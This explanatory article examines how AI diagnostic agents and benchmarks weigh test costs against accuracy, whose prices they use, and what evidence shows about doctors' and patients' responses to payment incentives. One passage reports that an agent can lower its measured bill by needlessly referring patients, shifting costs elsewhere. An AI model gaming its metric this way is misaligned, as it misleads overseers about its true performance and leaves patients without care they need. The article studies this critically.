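The dollar figures in the results are US costs estimated afterward by another program, also based on a language model. With the model DeepSeek-V3 on cases adapted from medical exams, *GraphDx* cut the average bill from $1,063 to $537 and raised the share of successful diagnoses from 67.8% to 88.7%. Medical experts reviewed 143 of the cost estimates and differed from the program by $226 on average. The bill probably did fall, but with errors of that size I wouldn't put much weight on the exact saving.

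### A budget and its hidden exchange rate

With a budget, the agent maximizes accuracy on the condition that its average spending stays within a limit. The standard way to solve such a problem is to turn the condition into a term of the objective:

accuracy − λ × (average cost − budget)

Here λ is called a multiplier, and the method looks for the value at which the agent just keeps to its budget. At that value, λ is the extra accuracy that one more dollar of budget would buy. Because the budget is a fixed number, an agent that maximizes this expression behaves like one that is penalized λ for each dollar it spends. Whoever sets the budget therefore also sets an exchange rate between accuracy and dollars, usually without seeing it.

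For example, the invented test from the previous section was worth $410 to a patient with a 2% chance of disease, $1,775 at 5% and $2,600 at 20%, with health converted to money at $100,000 per QALY. If a clinic has 100 patients of each kind and the test costs $300, the best plan is to test the 20% group first, then the 5% group, then the 2% group, until the money runs out.

| Budget | Patients tested | Health bought by one more dollar | Implied price of a QALY |
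|---|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | 150 | $5.92 | $17,000 |
| $75,000 | 250 | $1.37 | $73,000 |
| $100,000 | 300 | $0 | No limit |

When a manager cuts the budget from $75,000 to $45,000, the price the clinic will pay for a year of healthy life falls from about $73,000 to $17,000. Half of the patients at 5% then go without a test worth almost six times its cost.

The exchange rate between money and accuracy also depends on whether the limit applies to average spending or to each patient. An average limit lets the agent save on easy cases and spend more on hard ones, with the same rate for everyone. If the limit is per patient, the rate is zero for someone whose diagnosis costs less than the limit and can be very high for someone who needs one more scan than it allows.

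Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GPAGENTBENCH-2K*, built a test environment around an average limit, using 2,428 records of visits to general practitioners. The agent can question the patient, examine, order tests, diagnose, treat or refer to a specialist. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5 (7B), with a limit of $100 in tests per visit. The multiplier starts at zero, and training adjusts it again and again:

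new λ = old λ + step size × (average cost − limit), but never below zero

If the agent overspends, λ rises and tests become less attractive. In principle, λ keeps rising until the agent complies. But the trained model still spent $435 per visit, down from $445 before training. Under the update rule, λ should still have been rising, so training never reached the exchange rate that a $100 limit implies.

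The environment has a second limit, which allows no wrong referral decisions. The trained model still failed to refer 82.1% of the patients who needed a specialist, down from 89.6%. Chen and colleagues capped the multiplier for this limit at 6 to keep training stable. Once a multiplier reaches its cap, the constraint becomes a penalty with a fixed weight. They acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that either limit will be met.

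The paper gives no reason for choosing $100. On its price list an ultrasound costs $250, a CT scan $500 and an MRI $700, so one MRI uses up the allowance for seven visits. The list combines Medicare fees with the prices an urgent-care chain charges patients without insurance. The agent's bill adds the two together as if they were the same kind of cost.

This bill leaves out the specialist's fee and any tests the specialist orders, so an agent can lower its measured spending by referring patients and shifting the cost to someone else's budget. Among the 16 untrained models that Chen and colleagues tested, Kimi K2.6 spent the least, at $34 per visit, but it referred 71.8% of the patients whom a general practitioner could have treated. The environment counts an unneeded referral as a safety failure but assigns it no dollar cost.

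### An instruction in the prompt

The simplest method is to ask the model to consider cost. Chen and colleagues gave all 16 models a prompt that includes the line "Be cost-conscious and safety-first", but no prices and no mention of the $100. The models' average bills ranged from $34 to $484. The prompt doesn't specify how to weigh cost against safety, so each model used its own weighting, presumably based on what it had learned in training about careful medicine.

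Showing the agent prices doesn't fix this by itself. The models that Wu and colleagues tested on chest pain all had the same price list, but their total costs still differed greatly.

A doctor can read an instruction and object to it, which is harder with a weight inside a neural network. But two people can read the same instruction and expect different tests. A hospital that changes its language model may also change how the agent weighs cost against diagnostic accuracy, even if the prompt stays the same.

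### Microsoft's benchmark and its panel of doctors

MAI-DxO, Microsoft's panel of five simulated doctors, is given both an instruction about cost and a budget. Nori and colleagues tested it on SDBench, a set of 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient, and the agent or human doctor has to find out the rest.

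A second language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the agent asks for it specifically. If the agent orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible result. In early trials it answered "Not Available" instead, but this hinted that the agent was on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's answers, flagged eight as potentially problematic and found none that gave away the diagnosis. But a model with access to the diagnosis may still generate cleaner results than a real laboratory would return, which would make tests look more useful than they are.

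The total cost includes visits and tests. Each visit costs $300 and covers all the questions the agent asks before it next orders tests. To price a test, a language model translates the order into standard billing codes and looks them up in a price table that a large US health system published in 2023 under federal transparency rules. This worked for more than 98% of tests, and a language model estimated the prices of the rest.

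Besides the three members introduced in the first section, the panel has a Dr. Challenger, who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and a Dr. Checklist, who checks that the orders are valid and the reasoning is consistent. Dr. Stewardship follows an instruction, not a formula. In a published transcript, Dr. Stewardship approves a set of blood tests because they are all cheap, and later approves a needle biopsy of tissue beside the kidney because the diagnosis requires tissue. Dr. Stewardship doesn't compare the tests' prices with the value of their results in either case.

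The panel can also run with a budget. Another call to a language model then estimates the bill so far and the price of each proposed test, and the panel can cancel tests after seeing these estimates. In the most expensive version, several panels work on the case separately and another panel picks the best answer.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
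| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

All three versions of MAI-DxO in the table run on o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The panel without a budget spent 40% less than o3 alone and was slightly more accurate. Part of the saving came from asking questions before ordering tests. One patient, in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had swallowed hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer first and reached the right diagnosis for $795. It is unclear how much of the overall saving is due to Dr. Stewardship, because the five roles worked together.

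These gains may not carry over to other models and cases. When *GraphDx* ran MAI-DxO on three other language models with real hospital records, the panel was less accurate than the plain model in all three comparisons and more expensive in two. That result comes from the developers of a competing system, but it suggests that the panel needs a strong underlying model.

### What an extra correct diagnosis costs

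Between the budgeted panel and the several-panel version, there is a real trade-off. The second costs $4,788 more per case and gets 5.6 more cases in every hundred right:

$4,788 / 0.056 = about $85,000 per extra correct diagnosis

Over the 304 cases, this comes to 17 more correct diagnoses for about $1.46 million. The expensive version is a better choice than the budgeted one only if a correct diagnosis is worth more than $85,000. At $100,000 per QALY, each extra diagnosis would have to gain the patient about 0.85 QALYs to be worth that much. That gain is plausible for a treatable cancer but not for a disease with no treatment. SDBench has no data on patient outcomes.

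The version without a budget is an awkward middle option. Moving up to it from the budgeted version costs about $117,000 per extra correct diagnosis, while moving on from there to several panels costs only about $68,000. No single exchange rate would make it the best of the three. A hospital that used the budgeted version for half its patients and several panels for the other half would get 82.7% right at $4,790, against 81.9% at $4,735. (The difference is two or three cases out of 304, so it could be chance.)

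Nori and colleagues don't state the size of the budget behind the 79.9% result or why they chose it, so the reader can't tell what exchange rate, if any, the designers had in mind.

The comparison with doctors needs some care because all 21 were generalists, who would normally refer such cases to a specialist, and the rules barred them from using search engines or AI tools. They saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI results in the table cover all 304. When MAI-DxO ran on those 56 cases without a budget, ordering one test at a time as the doctors did, it got 83.9% right at $3,991. It was far more accurate than the doctors but about $1,000 more expensive. The claim that MAI-DxO is cheaper than doctors holds for the budgeted version.

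The most serious limit of SDBench for the question of cost is that it contains no healthy patients and none with a harmless condition. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore couldn't measure false positives and don't know whether the gains extend to everyday medicine. Because SDBench has nobody like the healthy men with abnormal scans in the back-pain example, an unneeded scan can add to the bill but can't lead to surgery on somebody who was well. An agent tuned on these cases will probably test too much in a clinic where most patients get better by themselves.

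### Whose prices the agents use

| System | Benefit it counts | Source of the costs | Whose cost that is | What sets the trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, from Nori and colleagues | Correct diagnosis | One health system's published prices, and $300 per visit | The hospital's charge to whoever pays | A budget of unstated size and an instruction |
| The trained agent of Chen and colleagues | Correct diagnosis and treatment | Medicare fees and self-pay prices | A public insurer's and an uninsured patient's, mixed | An average limit of $100 per visit |
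| The agent of Ma and colleagues | Rank of the correct diagnosis | Dollar figures with no stated source | No identifiable party's | λ = 0.5 |
| *GraphDx* | Value of the findings a test can check | A language model's labels | No identifiable party's | The ratio, and the language model's judgment |
| ACTMED, from Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues | Information gain | The same cost for every test | Nobody's | A cap of three tests and a stopping rule |
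| The environment of Wu and colleagues | Diagnostic accuracy | Medicare's national average rates | A public insurer's | The language model's judgment |

None of these systems bases its trade-off on what a correct diagnosis is worth to a patient, an insurer or anyone else. The developers mostly needed some number to make the cost term work, and almost any number will do for comparing agents. Nori and colleagues defend their prices on these grounds, as approximate but the same for every agent. This is a fair defense of a benchmark, but a hospital that adopted the agent would also adopt the number its developers chose.

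The table also lacks several parties' costs. No system uses an insured patient's out-of-pocket cost, which for most Americans determines whether they can afford the test. None uses a private insurer's negotiated rate as such, or the hospital's marginal cost. If the hospital is paid fee-for-service, most of the $5,454 per case that budgeted MAI-DxO saves compared with o3 alone is income the hospital loses, which the results don't reflect. The systems also don't count the doctor's time to read and follow up on results, the patient's travel and lost wages, or the longer wait for the next person who needs the scanner.

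Most physical harms are missing as well. Nori and colleagues treat price as a rough stand-in for invasiveness and delay, but a cheaper test can be more harmful. Chen and colleagues list a CT scan at $200 less than an MRI, so an agent that minimizes the bill will choose CT whenever either would do, even though CT exposes the patient to radiation and MRI does not. Only *GraphDx* includes invasiveness in a test's score, and its labels don't cover radiation.

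Ma and colleagues come closest to a fuller account. They list the price, radiation dose, duration, invasiveness and burden of six kinds of evidence, including an abdominal CT at $800, 8 millisieverts and 20 minutes, and a biopsy at $1,500 with no radiation and the highest score for invasiveness. But the reward they use to train the agent counts only dollars. Including the other measures would require an exchange rate for each, such as dollars per millisievert, and they suggest that local clinicians help set these rates.

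## What the same test costs the patient, the insurer, the hospital and the doctor

Most agents in the previous section that count dollars use a single price list. To see how much that matters, we can return to the hypothetical test from the value-of-information section and enter each party's cost in turn.

These costs are invented too. The hospital's list price is $2,400, and it bills an uninsured patient the full amount. The insurer has negotiated a price of $900. An insured patient pays $150 of that, half as much as in the first section, because her plan is more generous. The hospital's marginal cost is $100. A hospital on a fixed payment bears that $100 and receives nothing extra. A fee-for-service hospital collects $900 and spends $100, so it gains $800, which makes its cost −$800.

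Testing is worthwhile when the probability of disease exceeds (C + 500) / 45,500, the threshold derived earlier, where C is the cost of the test. We assume for now that every party gives the patient's health full weight, so only C differs between them.

| Party | Cost of the test (C) | Lowest probability at which it would test | Net gain at 1% | Net gain at 2% | Net gain at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
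| Uninsured patient | $2,400 | 6.4% | −$2,400 | −$1,990 | −$625 |
| Insurer | $900 | 3.1% | −$900 | −$490 | $875 |
| Insured patient | $150 | 1.4% | −$150 | $260 | $1,625 |
| Hospital on a fixed payment | $100 | 1.3% | −$100 | $310 | $1,675 |
| Hospital on fee-for-service | −$800 | No lower limit | $800 | $1,210 | $2,575 |

At a 2% chance of disease, the test's health benefit is worth $410. That exceeds the test's cost to the insured patient and both hospitals, but not its cost to the insurer or the uninsured patient. They all assume the same test accuracy, probability of disease and harm from needless treatment.

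At a probability of 1%, no result would change the treatment, so the test doesn't improve the patient's health, and everyone except the fee-for-service hospital is worse off. That hospital would also gain $800 at 60%, where the doctor should treat the patient whatever the result. It doesn't lose money by testing at any probability.

At 5%, only the uninsured patient would decline the test. It would give her a health benefit worth $1,775 but cost her $2,400. With insurance, she would pay $150 and be $1,625 better off. An agent that minimized each patient's own costs would therefore order the test for an insured woman and withhold it from an uninsured one with the same symptoms and risk. Such a policy would carry the unfairness of the insurance system into diagnosis, even though counting only the patient's costs sounds like the kindest choice.

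(The insurer's $900 is the full negotiated price. If we subtract the patient's $150, the insurer would test from 2.7% instead of 3.1%, and it would still decline at 2%.)

Much of this money only moves from one party to another. The patient pays $150 and the insurer pays $750, but the hospital gains $800, so the combined loss is the $100 the hospital spent on the test. Counting everyone's costs, the test is worth ordering at a probability of 1.3% or higher.

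An extra MRI scan costs a hospital much less than the average one because equipment and staff costs are largely fixed. *Cost Analysis of Magnetic Resonance Imaging and Computed Tomography in Cardiology* reports that equipment makes up about 50% of the cost of a heart MRI at a European university hospital, and staff time about 37%. *Cost of Magnetic Resonance Imaging (MRI) and Computed Tomography (CT) scan* reports that equipment accounted for 87.6% of the cost of an MRI without contrast dye at a Malaysian hospital.

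But this holds only while the scanner has free time. Once it is fully booked, each extra scan makes another patient wait, and an agent that ordered thousands more scans would lead the hospital to buy a second machine. So a marginal cost of $100 may be right for a single order but too low for a setting that applies to every order.

### Real prices for one scan

Real prices differ even more than the invented ones. Since 2021, US hospitals have had to publish their prices for common services. Chang and Psek (2024), in *The relationship between community social risk factors and regional hospital-reported cash, negotiated*, collected the prices that 2,386 hospitals had reported by May 2022, adjusted them for local wages and calculated medians across areas of the country. One of the services was an MRI of the brain before and after contrast dye. The last column of the table below puts each of these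 prices into the invented example, whose probabilities are only illustrative.

| Type of price | Median price of the brain MRI | Lowest probability at which testing pays |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $4,533 | Never |
| Cash price for patients who pay for themselves | $2,556 | 6.7% |
| Price negotiated by commercial insurers | $1,749 | 4.9% |
| Medicaid, for people with low incomes | $520 | 2.2% |
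| Medicare, mainly for people over 65 | $392 | 2.0% |

The list price is more than eleven times what Medicare pays. It also exceeds $3,636, the most the invented test can be worth to anyone, so an agent that used list prices would never order the test. Probably few patients pay the list price, because hospitals offer uninsured people a cash price, which was about 55% of the list price across all 14 services in the data. The real cash price of the brain MRI happens to be close to the $2,400 that the uninsured patient pays in the invented example.

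The insurer's price also varies. Commercial prices for the brain MRI ranged from $950 to $3,109 across the middle half of areas. An agent that used the local commercial price would order the scan at a probability of 3.2% or higher if the price were $950, and 7.9% or higher if it were $3,109. In a study described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the highest negotiated price for a common radiology service averaged 3.8 times the lowest in the same hospital. Some insurers had negotiated different prices for different plans they managed.

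Where the patient goes for the scan matters about as much as who pays for it. *Imaging Services are the Second Most Common Outpatient Service* (Sarfo and Burke, 2026) examined 2022 claims from people with insurance through an employer and found that the most complex level of imaging without contrast dye cost $1,416 on average in a hospital's outpatient department and $387 in a doctor's office. In the invented example, switching from the hospital price to the office price would reduce the lowest probability worth testing from 4.2% to 1.9%. An agent that sent patients to the cheaper scanner could save more than one that skipped a few scans, without anyone missing a diagnosis, but it can't compare locations if its price list has only one price per test.

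Insured patients pay a smaller amount themselves, and it is less well documented. Privately insured neurology patients paid an average of $84 toward an MRI in 2001 and $242 in 2016, according to research reported in Health Imaging's *70% of patients pay some out-of-pocket costs for their neuroimaging*. Patients in another study, described in Health Imaging's *Patients drive past lower-cost MRI options even after price shopping*, paid an average of about $307 toward a leg MRI. The invented figure of $150 is therefore on the low side.

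All these prices are a few years old and have probably risen. At 26 children's hospitals, negotiated prices for a brain MRI went up 6.6% between 2023 and 2024, according to Radiology Business' *Hospital transparency efforts fail to curb rising imaging prices*.

### Who receives the benefit

So far every party has counted the full $410 health benefit at 2%, but only the patient receives it. A hospital that looked only at its own accounts would order no tests under a fixed payment, because it would lose $100 on each, and would test everyone under fee-for-service. The thresholds of 1.3% and "no lower limit" assume that the hospital values the patient's health as much as the patient does, and they differ only because of how the hospital is paid.

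An early diagnosis saves an insurer money by making later care unnecessary, but by then the patient may have a different insurer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that early treatment of a sick patient saves $20,000 of care five years later. At a 5% chance of disease, the test finds 45 sick people in every 1,000 patients, so it saves $900 per patient tested, which exactly covers the negotiated price. If 15% of members leave the insurer each year, only 44% remain after five years, and the insurer can expect to save only $399 per patient tested. The other $501 goes to whichever company or public program covers the people who left. This leaves out what the insurer pays for the treatment itself, which would make the test an even worse deal for the insurer. An agent that served only the insurer's financial interests would therefore decline a test that is worth $1,775 to the patient.

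In another of Wachter's examples, the incentives are the reverse of those in his back-pain case. A 58-year-old woman with obesity has prediabetes and early sleep apnea, and her doctor thinks a GLP-1 drug, one of the new weight-loss medicines, could change the course of her health. The insurer would pay for the drug now, but much of the benefit would come years later. A test that leads to such a treatment has the same timing problem.

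Doctors have a different reason to depart from the patient's interest. A doctor who misses a disease may face blame, a lawsuit and distress, but pays almost nothing toward an unnecessary test. Suppose a missed disease costs the doctor the equivalent of $20,000 if there was no test, and nothing if a test came back negative. For a patient with a 1% chance of disease, ordering the test is then worth $200 to the doctor and nothing to the patient. If reading the result takes $30 of the doctor's time, the doctor gains by testing anyone whose probability of disease is above 0.15%, about a tenth of the insured patient's threshold.

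### How doctors respond to payment and lawsuits

These calculations would matter less if doctors ignored such incentives, and much of the best evidence suggests that they don't.

Doctors earn money most directly from the scans they order when they own the scanner. In the early 2000s, some American orthopedists and neurologists bought their own MRI scanners. *Acquisition of MRI equipment by doctors drives up imaging use and spending* follows the patients of doctors who began billing for scans between 1999 and 2005. After orthopedists began billing, the number of MRI scans within 30 days of a patient's first visit rose by about 38%. Spending on the patients' other care rose too. The trade publication DOTmed reports that the study covered 11,844 orthopedists, 3,535 of whom began billing for MRI during the study period. Baker, who wrote the study, found no major difference between owners and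 non-owners before the purchases, then a distinct jump when the owners acquired their scanners.

But comparing owners with non-owners can exaggerate the effect of ownership, because doctors who already plan to order more scans have more reason to buy a scanner. To deal with this, *In-office magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) equipment ownership and MRI volume* (2015) compares 23 orthopedic practices that acquired a scanner with 23 similar ones that did not, using Medicare claims from a year before and a year after the purchase. The change in scanning was small and not statistically significant. Doctors in the practices that bought scanners had already been ordering more scans.

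The two results are hard to reconcile fully. The later study is much smaller, covers only Medicare patients, and relies on a survey that the orthopedic surgeons' academy supported. With 46 practices, it could miss a moderate increase. Its results are still a fair objection to simple comparisons of owners and non-owners. But Baker found that doctors' ordering changed when they began to bill, which their earlier habits don't easily explain, so the balance of evidence still favors an effect.

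The AI-specific case for the broader contrast between fee-for-service and fixed payment relies more on expert argument than on measurement. Kocher, Zhao and Duffy conclude in *Thinking About the Impact of AI on U.S. Health Care Costs*, which they describe as a thought exercise, that AI is more likely to raise total spending than to slow it as long as fee-for-service dominates, even if it improves care.

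Fee-for-service rates generally reflect the time and effort that a clinician is expected to spend, says Caroline Pearson, who directs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a nonprofit that evaluates new health technology. Once software does the work, she explains, a provider can bill for the same service many times at very little cost (interview in Shryock, 2026, *Why fee-for-service could push AI's health care costs up, not down*).

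Pearson also notes that accountable care organizations, groups of doctors and hospitals that take some responsibility for the total cost of their patients' care, have been slow to adopt AI that saves money, even though they should be its most eager buyers. She argues that they need good evidence that a tool improves health and lowers total cost, and have not found it convincing so far, whereas a fee-for-service hospital can buy a tool simply because it raises revenue. If she is right, the first diagnostic agents to spread widely may be the ones that increase testing.

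In *Impact of physician self-referral on use of imaging services within an episode* (2009), MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, raised the option of paying doctors for bundles of services that they often provide together. Under a bundle, an extra scan brings in no extra fee. As the first table in this section shows, this removes the $800 reward for a useless test, but it gives a hospital that considers only its budget a $100 incentive to skip a useful one.

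### Testing without the threat of a lawsuit

The effect of lawsuits is hard to isolate because almost every American patient can sue. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found an exception in the military's health system. Active-duty soldiers cannot sue over poor care from a military doctor in a base hospital. They can sue over care in a civilian hospital, and their family members can sue in either place.

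The researchers compared soldiers treated on and off base. Base hospitals may differ from civilian ones for reasons unrelated to the law, so to remove those differences, they made the same comparison among patients who could sue in both places. They also examined what happened when base hospitals closed and soldiers had to move to civilian hospitals, where they gained the right to sue. The data covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, and the analysis focused on hospital stays.

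*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that patients who could not sue received about 5% less care, measured by spending, and 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence from deaths and readmissions that these patients did worse, though they did not regard this as conclusive.

The gap between 5% and 22% suggests that fear of lawsuits affects tests much more than treatment, as the doctor's hypothetical threshold of 0.15% would predict. The size of the effect may differ elsewhere because soldiers are healthier than most patients and military doctors are more likely to be on a salary. A doctor who also earns a fee for each test might respond differently. Since the results come from hospital stays, they don't directly measure how often fear of a lawsuit leads to an MRI for a man with back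 pain in a clinic.

In a survey of 211 doctors in Jordan, 84.4% reported practicing some defensive medicine, mainly by ordering extra tests, according to *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan*. This evidence is much weaker than the military comparison because the survey used a convenience sample and relied on doctors' reports of their own behavior.

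These findings are a warning for anyone who trains or scores an agent on doctors' past orders. If doctors ordered some of those tests because they feared a lawsuit or earned money from a scanner, an agent that closely matches their orders gets credit for serving the doctors' interests, even if nobody wrote those interests into its objective.

### How patients respond to prices

If doctors' incentives distort testing, one might let patients decide, since they receive the health benefit, and make them pay part of the cost. Insurers have tried this with deductibles, the amounts patients must pay each year before insurance starts to contribute.

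Brot-Goldberg, Chandra and colleagues (2017), in *What Does a Deductible Do?*, studied a large company that had offered its employees free health care and then moved them all to a high-deductible plan. The available doctors and services stayed the same. The employees had a median income of at least $125,000, and the company put money into their health accounts that roughly matched the average new cost. It also gave them an online tool for comparing prices. These employees should have been as able as any patients to learn to buy medical care wisely.

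Total spending fell by 11.8% to 13.8%. Essentially all of the saving came from people getting less care. They showed no sign of learning to find cheaper providers, even in the second year. They cut back on potentially wasteful imaging, but also on preventive care and on drugs for diabetes and high blood pressure.

They also responded to the wrong price, the one they faced that month instead of what the care would add to their costs for the year. Nearly all of the reduction came in months that people began before reaching their deductible, when care looked expensive. Many of the sickest employees cut back even though they could be almost certain of passing the deductible later in the year, so an early scan would have cost them little in the end.

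An agent could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it is February and the insured patient from the start of this section has not met her deductible, so she would owe the full $900 for the test. An agent that took the $900 from her insurance record would order the test only above a probability of 3.1%. But if she has an illness that will take her past the deductible by summer, paying for the test now mostly replaces bills she would have paid later. Her true cost may be nearer to $150, which would make the test worth ordering from a probability of 1.4%.

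An agent might also do better than the employees did, because it can compare prices without tiring. The leg-MRI patients in the Health Imaging report had a median of 16 scan locations within a 30-minute drive, and many still went past cheaper ones.

Some evidence on deductibles is more favorable. A research summary from NIHCM, a health-care research foundation, describes a study in which high-deductible plans cut spending on low-value imaging by $5.70 per person. Most of the reduction came from people having fewer such scans, and some came from price shopping. The reduction is small, and patients may also have cut valuable care.

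Cutting valuable care can have severe consequences. *The Health Costs of Cost Sharing* (Chandra, Flack and Obermeyer, 2024) used a quirk in Medicare's drug insurance. In the years it covered, patients paid about a quarter of the cost of their drugs until total spending for the calendar year reached roughly $2,500, and then paid the full cost. People join in the month they turn 65, and the limit was the same whenever they joined, so someone who joined in February had to stretch the same allowance over seven more months than someone who joined in September. Since people don't choose their birthdays, the researchers could treat this difference almost as if it were random.

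Among people with high drug spending, each $100 reduction in the monthly allowance raised the death rate by 0.0164 percentage points a month, an increase of 13.9%. Chandra and colleagues report that the patients who most needed heart medication, those at highest risk of heart attack and stroke, gave up about four times as many days of it as those at lower risk. In a separate survey of people of Medicare age, only a third thought that missing their drugs for up to a month could have serious consequences. Paying to prevent these interruptions would have cost about $11,321 per year of life gained, far below the $100,000 per QALY used in the examples here.

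The study concerns drugs, and the size of the effect shouldn't be applied to tests, because suddenly stopping some heart drugs is dangerous in itself and skipping a scan has no equivalent risk. But with tests too, patients facing a higher price probably don't reliably give up the least valuable care first, since they often can't tell which care that is. An agent would therefore be wrong to treat a patient's reluctance to pay as evidence that a test is worth little to her.

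### Price as a stand-in for everything else

Nori and colleagues let price stand in roughly for invasiveness and delay, which saves designers from having to measure each burden separately.

A brain MRI takes as long and is just as noisy whether the bill is $392 or $4,533, so a difference in price between two patients doesn't reflect a difference in burden. Price is a slightly better guide to burden when comparing different tests. A colonoscopy costs far more than a blood test on every price list, and it is far more unpleasant. But in Chang and Psek's data, the median list price of a colonoscopy is $2,994, about a third less than that of a brain MRI, even though a colonoscopy can perforate the bowel. At Medicare's rates, the colonoscopy costs twice as much as the MRI, so whether price ranks the two tests correctly depends on whose price is used.

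The best-known failure of cost as a stand-in for medical need comes from another part of medicine. Many American health systems use software to pick out patients who would benefit from extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program and the health records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients. The program was meant to find the people with the greatest medical needs, but it predicted how much each person's care would cost in the following year.

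The program predicted cost quite well. Black and White patients with the same score later had roughly the same costs, and race was not among the program's inputs. But at the same score, Black patients were sicker. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the help, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients, so a program that predicted spending accurately was bound to underestimate their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes for the lower spending, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

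The researchers then simulated a program without this gap by replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new versions of the program on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up.

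Doctors corrected little of this, although they could consider things the program had missed when they decided whom to enroll. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random choice among patients with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing the sickest at each score would have produced 26.9%. This suggests that a doctor's review may do little to correct a badly chosen objective.

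The program did not order tests, and it used cost to measure need, whereas a diagnostic agent uses cost to measure burden. None of the agents in the previous section estimates a patient's needs from past bills, but an agent could easily come to do so if, for example, an insurer trained it to value a diagnosis by the later spending it prevents. Treating a Black patient's illness would then appear to save less, because the health system would have spent less on it, and the test that finds the illness would seem less valuable.

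Local prices could create a similar problem on the cost side. Chang and Psek found that list, cash and commercial prices tended to be higher in areas with more uninsured people, more Hispanic residents and more people with limited English. The correlations were weak, none above 0.31, and we can't tell from the data what caused them. Still, an agent that used local prices to decide when to test would, on average, order slightly fewer tests in those areas for patients with the same chance of disease.

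A good reply to much of this is that a common price list, which Nori and colleagues defend as at least the same for every agent, also treats patients alike. Two people with the same risk get the same test whatever their insurance. Medicare's rates, which Wu and colleagues use, suit this purpose well. Medicare's price for the brain MRI was between $377 and $444 in the middle half of areas, and of the 23 social characteristics that Chang and Psek examined, only the share of uninsured residents was related to it.

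But a common price list still has to use somebody's prices. In a benchmark, the choice of list mostly changes the total bill, though it can also change which agent appears to spend less if the agents favor different tests. When an agent orders tests in a clinic, the choice changes which patients get a scan. If the brain MRI were as informative as the invented test, an agent using Medicare's price of $392 would order it for a patient with a 2% chance of disease, but an agent using the commercial insurers' price of $1,749 would not.

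## How much doctors overtest and undertest

Doctors both overtest and undertest, often in the same department and with the same test. Payment and the fear of lawsuits explain part of this, but doctors also misjudge which patients are likely to be sick. These two causes need different remedies, because putting a price on tests changes how high a patient's risk must be before a doctor or an agent orders one but doesn't correct a wrong estimate of that risk.

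### How to recognize the two errors

The simplest measure is a test's yield, the share of results that come back positive. A low yield suggests that doctors are testing people who are unlikely to be sick. *Computed Tomography Angiography for Detection of Pulmonary Embolism in Western Australia* reports the yield of the CT scan that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Between 2003 and 2015, the number of scans per 10,000 people rose from 3.3 to 17.1 a year. The yield among emergency patients rose from 12.7% to 17.4% by 2005 and then fell to 12.2%.

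Yield is an average, so it can look good even when many scans are wasted. A doctor who scans 100 patients with a 20% risk and another 100 with a 1% risk has a yield of 10.5%, which looks respectable even though half the scans had almost no chance of finding anything. Some positive scans also show small clots that would never have done harm. Yield also leaves out people who weren't scanned.

Auditors can measure overtesting and undertesting by comparing doctors' orders with a guideline, counting the tests ordered that it didn't call for and the tests it called for that nobody ordered. The count is only as good as the guideline, though. *Explaining variations in test ordering in primary care* points out that it may be possible to call a particular decision inappropriate only once the results are in, and sometimes not even then.

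A third method uses a statistical model to estimate each patient's risk, then checks whether doctors tested the patients at highest risk. But the model is trained on test results, and untested patients have none. Someone who goes home with an undetected clot may recover, die, or come back a week later with clearer symptoms. To measure undertesting, researchers therefore need other evidence about untested patients, such as whether they later became ill or died.

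Natural experiments can provide some evidence of undertesting. Chance sometimes affects how much testing a patient gets, for example through which doctors are on duty. If similar patients do better when they happen to arrive at a time of heavy testing, some of those who arrived at other times probably needed a test they didn't get. This method estimates an average effect for a group, so it can't identify which patients doctors should have tested.

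### Testing for heart attack

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, combine a risk model with a natural experiment to study heart testing in a large hospital's emergency department. Doctors there who suspect a blocked artery in the heart can order a stress test or a catheterization, in which they thread a thin tube into the heart's arteries. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a machine-learning model to predict, from what the hospital knew at the time of the visit, whether testing would lead to a stent or bypass surgery. They compared its predictions with the doctors' decisions and repeated the main analysis with national Medicare claims.

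The doctors tested many patients whom the model scored as low-risk, and those tests rarely led to treatment. Testing looked reasonably cost-effective on average, but many tests cost far more per year of life gained than health systems usually accept.

The doctors also left many high-risk patients untested. This alone doesn't prove a mistake, because a doctor can see things that aren't in the record, such as how ill a patient looks. So Mullainathan and Obermeyer followed the untested patients for the next 30 days, leaving out people whose age or other illnesses might have made invasive treatment a poor choice. The high-risk patients had heart attacks and other serious heart problems, and died, at rates high enough to justify testing under ordinary clinical standards.

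The natural experiment compared patients who arrived during different shifts. Some teams tested more than others, and patients don't choose which team is working. High-risk patients who arrived during high-testing shifts had fewer serious heart problems and fewer deaths. Across all patients, arriving during a high-testing shift made little difference to health, because so many of the extra tests went to people who didn't need them.

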